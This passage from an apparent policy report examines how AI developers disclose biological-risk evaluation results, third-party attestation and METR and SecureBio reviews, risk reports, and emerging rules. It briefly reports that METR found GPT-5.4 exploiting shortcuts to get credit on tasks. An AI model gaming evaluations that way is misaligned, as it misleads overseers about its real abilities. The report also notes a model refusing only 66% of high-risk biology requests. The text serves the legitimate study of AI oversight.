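| TroubleshootingBench, written answers | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.0% |

OpenAI now uses SecureBio's recommended format for the virology questions, so models' scores can be fairly compared with experts' scores. The report also shows how scores change with "reasoning effort", the amount of thinking a model does before it answers.

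Readers still need to look closely at the thresholds, because "below the threshold" can be true but could easily give the wrong impression. Three of the thresholds are meant to represent the 80th percentile of experts, a score only about a fifth of them would beat. GPT-5.6 scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, well below that level. But in OpenAI's o1 report of December 2024, the median score of 19 PhD scientists on the open-ended version was 42%. If this is the same group of experts, as it probably is, the best GPT-5.6 model did about as well as a typical expert.

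The other disclosures are less complete. OpenAI describes the questions in its biology tests but gives no example. For most tests, it says only that it tried various prompts and scaffolding "where relevant", and that further effort might bring out more ability, though for some of its protein design tests it lists the data and tools the model could use.

OpenAI also comes closer to giving a falsification condition. The models exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests in the table, so OpenAI treated them as "High" risk. They exceeded none of the three thresholds for "Critical", a higher level that includes helping experts create highly dangerous new threats. Readers can therefore see which results counted as warnings. But OpenAI does not say whether exceeding one Critical threshold would have led to a Critical rating or whether it would have taken all three.

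OpenAI's later reports also make it easier to see which results mattered. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts the tests used for the High and Critical ratings under separate headings from "additional informational assessments". Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic did not make this distinction.

GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026, shows how much refusals can distort a score. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, so any difference in their scores comes from what OpenAI allows each version to answer. Infobae reports that on a biological risk test built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores are below OpenAI's 80% threshold. Rosalind's score rose to 85% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct, though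 that adjustment probably overstates what the model knows.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the wider industry

Progress at OpenAI doesn't show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind made the same improvements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's tests now focus instead on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

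This makes comparison even harder. The companies could all use the same virology test to measure help for novices, but there is less agreement on how to test help for experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report uses protein and DNA design tasks, while Anthropic introduced an RNA design task in May 2026. OpenAI based two of the three thresholds for its tasks partly on a survey of 20 experts, so even if it explained the thresholds fully, readers would still have to rely on those experts' judgement of what score would be dangerous.

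The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that every company run all the tests that any company runs. This would solve much of the problem, but it would be expensive, and developers would have to share private tests with their competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a broader view. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its July 2026 edition graded nine companies:

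| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |

Information sharing was the best or joint-best area for all three, and the other six companies got a D+ or lower in it. Google DeepMind's equal grade for risk assessment does not show that it has caught up since the STREAM comparison, because the index measures different things. The index's grades combine many indicators, so they do not show whether a particular report includes expert scores or an example question.

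According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. A company can weaken its commitments to act on test results even while it discloses more about the tests.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows STREAM. Some of OpenAI's current practices match it, but OpenAI was already using expert baselines and internal thresholds before STREAM existed, and SecureBio had itself recommended the harder virology format. The match is therefore weak evidence that STREAM influenced OpenAI. Earlier checklists for AI testing have not been widely adopted either. *Evaluation Cards* partly attributes this to the work of filling in new forms by hand, which often duplicates information already in companies' model reports. STREAM should avoid some of this duplication,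 but a company still has to decide that the extra detail is worth publishing.

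## Outside checks on what the companies report

A company that met every STREAM criterion would still be describing its own work. Readers could judge whether its conclusion followed from its evidence, as Righetti did with o1-preview, but they would have to trust that the scores were accurate and that the company had left out nothing important. Outsiders can supply some of that trust, though how much depends on what they do:

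| Type of check | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes its methods, results and reasoning | Whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Attestation | An outsider sees details the company withheld and makes a public statement about them | That the details exist and fit the public account | Whether the test was any good, unless the outsider judged that too |
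| Methodology review | An outsider examines the company's methods and results | Whether the tests measure what the company claims | Mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests |
| Independent evaluation | An outsider runs its own tests on the model | What the model can do in the outsider's set-up | What it could do in a better one |

A methodology reviewer could approve a sound test plan without noticing that faulty software had marked correct answers wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends rerunning the company's own tests to catch such errors, especially when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. But to do this, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

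The Forum also describes "holistic review", in which an outsider follows the company's reasoning from test results to safety conclusion and looks for weak steps. Righetti's post on o1-preview was in effect a holistic review based only on public documents. A reviewer with inside access could have asked OpenAI whether the model could use the internet during ProtocolQA.

Independent evaluators can underestimate a model's abilities, just as companies can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's limit on a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. Outsiders can also overestimate a model. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could handle tasks that take people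 about 13 hours, but METR cut this estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts to get credit for some tasks.

### Keeping dangerous details private

McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company remove sensitive details from its public report so that they don't help attackers, give those details to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The company can do this whenever it reasonably believes publishing a detail would be against the public interest.

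Careful redaction can still leave readers with a lot of information. In the paper's invented sample question, the company blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can see that the model had to write a detailed procedure, roughly how long parts of its answer were, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

The value of an attestation depends on its wording. McCaslin and colleagues ask for "an attestation relevant to this information", which could mean anything from "we received the documents" to "we read them and agree with the company". They are stricter about elicitation, where they want the outsider to vouch that the testing was rigorous.

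METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of a strong attestation. METR read the risk report with and without its redactions, then said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts similar information into three tiers:

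- **Public:** the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation techniques. These networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets, which stay with the developer and the few others who need them.

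The two proposals overlap more than the tiers suggest. Both call for companies to publish human baselines and an example question, redacted if necessary. The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers on 18 March 2025, about a month before OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all left out example questions that spring, so they disclosed less than the industry's own association recommended.

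They disagree most about interpretation and elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to see how a company got from its scores to its decision. The Forum would share the details of that reasoning only within trusted networks. It would do the same with most elicitation details, although it acknowledges that many experts wanted these published and that its discussions reached no consensus.

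The Forum also does not ask anyone in the trusted network to report to the public. Specialists might see more than any public report could safely contain, but ordinary readers would not know whether a specialist had looked or what they thought. Under STREAM, the company has to publish the details or show that an outsider has seen them.

Some experts consulted by the Forum argued that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Such disclosures give attackers less to exploit, and readers need the evidence to check the claim. This argument would have applied to OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview and novices. It applies less to newer models, because OpenAI and Anthropic now treat several of them as able to give novices meaningful help. As companies have better reasons to keep details private, attestation becomes more important.

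### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows what a methodology review can achieve. Anyone can download the model's weights and train away its safeguards, so before releasing it OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on biology and cybersecurity tasks to see whether an attacker could bring it up to the "High" risk level.

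OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run them.

METR was one of the reviewers. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI required METR's suggestions to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

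METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Several asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, whose score was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, clarified its assumptions about attackers' resources, and published more about refusals. It said in its model report it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR counted one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

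That recommendation was for clear criteria for rating a model "High", which is close to what STREAM calls a falsification condition. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, so METR could not tell whether OpenAI had set a sensible standard in advance. About a year later, OpenAI published thresholds for individual tests in its GPT-5.6 report, though METR's request may not have been the reason.

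METR had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval, and OpenAI asked it to remove one passage. In discussing how OpenAI had responded on the "High" criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it disclosed the removal in a footnote. But readers lost information about the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully adopted.

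The review improved OpenAI's tests and made it public that the criteria were unclear. It did not independently confirm that gpt-oss was below the "High" level, because METR had not run the experiments and had no published criteria to compare the results with.

### Who controls the check

OpenAI decided what METR could see, which suggestions it could make and whether it could publish. METR's earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar approval process. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline.

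The sample contract clauses OpenAI has published give the company more power than this description suggests. Assessors need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models and the assessors' own work on them. An assessor who concluded that a model was too dangerous to release could not say so publicly beforehand unless OpenAI agreed. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used the clauses to suppress such a warning, but readers can see only the assessors' reports that OpenAI approved for publication.

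SecureBio, which makes the virology test that all three companies used, has tried to keep more of this control for itself. Its rules build on a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under these rules, SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses any funding and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

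It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. A large gap could mean a model had seen the less closely guarded questions during training.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published its own report, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests, provided a version of the model without trained refusals, and suggested ways to get the best performance out of it, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio found that the model scored higher than any human expert on each of its four knowledge tests. On three of them, the model also scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

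SecureBio's score of about 54% on the virology test is close to the 55.5% that OpenAI reported as the best GPT-5.6 result. They may have used different settings, but the similarity is some reassurance that OpenAI reported the test accurately. It does not show that the test is a good measure of the threat, since both used the same one.

After the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also tested whether the model's safeguards could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and published the results. The model answered 99% of the safe requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

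It is unclear how SecureBio's rules fit with OpenAI's standard contract, since an evaluator cannot guarantee publication if the developer has to approve it. SecureBio still depends on OpenAI for early access and for versions without safeguards. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could invite someone else next time.

### Whole risk reports

Righetti and his co-authors mostly examine individual tests, while Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* looks at the company as a whole. It argues that asking companies to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, will produce poor evidence because people who have to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it. If the company is likely to release the model anyway, they will also be under pressure to make the argument sound stronger than it is.

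The author would prefer a risk report, which collects all the significant evidence for and against serious risk, including evidence that doesn't come from tests. It would cover security incidents, misbehaviour by models, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not need to state an overall level of risk. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI, and a reader who rejects a company's argument can still use its evidence.

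The main objection to risk reports is that they let companies off too easily. Developers should have to show that their models are safe, and they can avoid looking for evidence of danger. If a safety case fails, the public hears that the company cannot show its model is safe, but if a risk report finds little, the public may take the lack of evidence of danger as permission to continue. The author agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases that few people will act on. A company could still include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

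McCaslin and colleagues are more favourable to safety cases, which they call "an excellent example" of connecting evidence to conclusions. Their falsification condition partly addresses Redwood's worry, because a company that has said in advance what would change its mind will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

STREAM would have prompted OpenAI to include the missing expert score in its o1-preview report. A risk report should have drawn attention to the unfinished laboratory study, which mattered more to the question about novices than any written test. Two graders could probably agree on whether a report gives an expert score, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether it contains all the significant evidence. A risk report also needs well-described tests, so companies could sensibly use STREAM for that part.

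Redwood's proposal calls for more outside checking. Named experts with no financial ties to the company would review the redactions against a published policy, request more information and give their own view of the risk. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report themselves, though the author admits that staff might then become less open with one another. The author also suggests letting outside groups apply to be reviewers under published criteria, which would make it harder for the company to pick friendly ones.

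### What laws and agreements require

Few rules yet require any of this. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The European Commission was due to start enforcing that law on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see details that the public does not. These reports must describe how the company intends its model to behave. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, GovAI's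 Chan (2026) argues that the description must include every detail that could significantly affect the most serious risks, as well as the system prompts (standing instructions) that the model receives in each of the company's own products. He suggests that the AI Office look for omissions by comparing the description with the company's advertisements and tests, and with system prompts that outsiders have extracted. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but does not explain what that means in practice, so companies still have considerable discretion over how much an evaluator can see.
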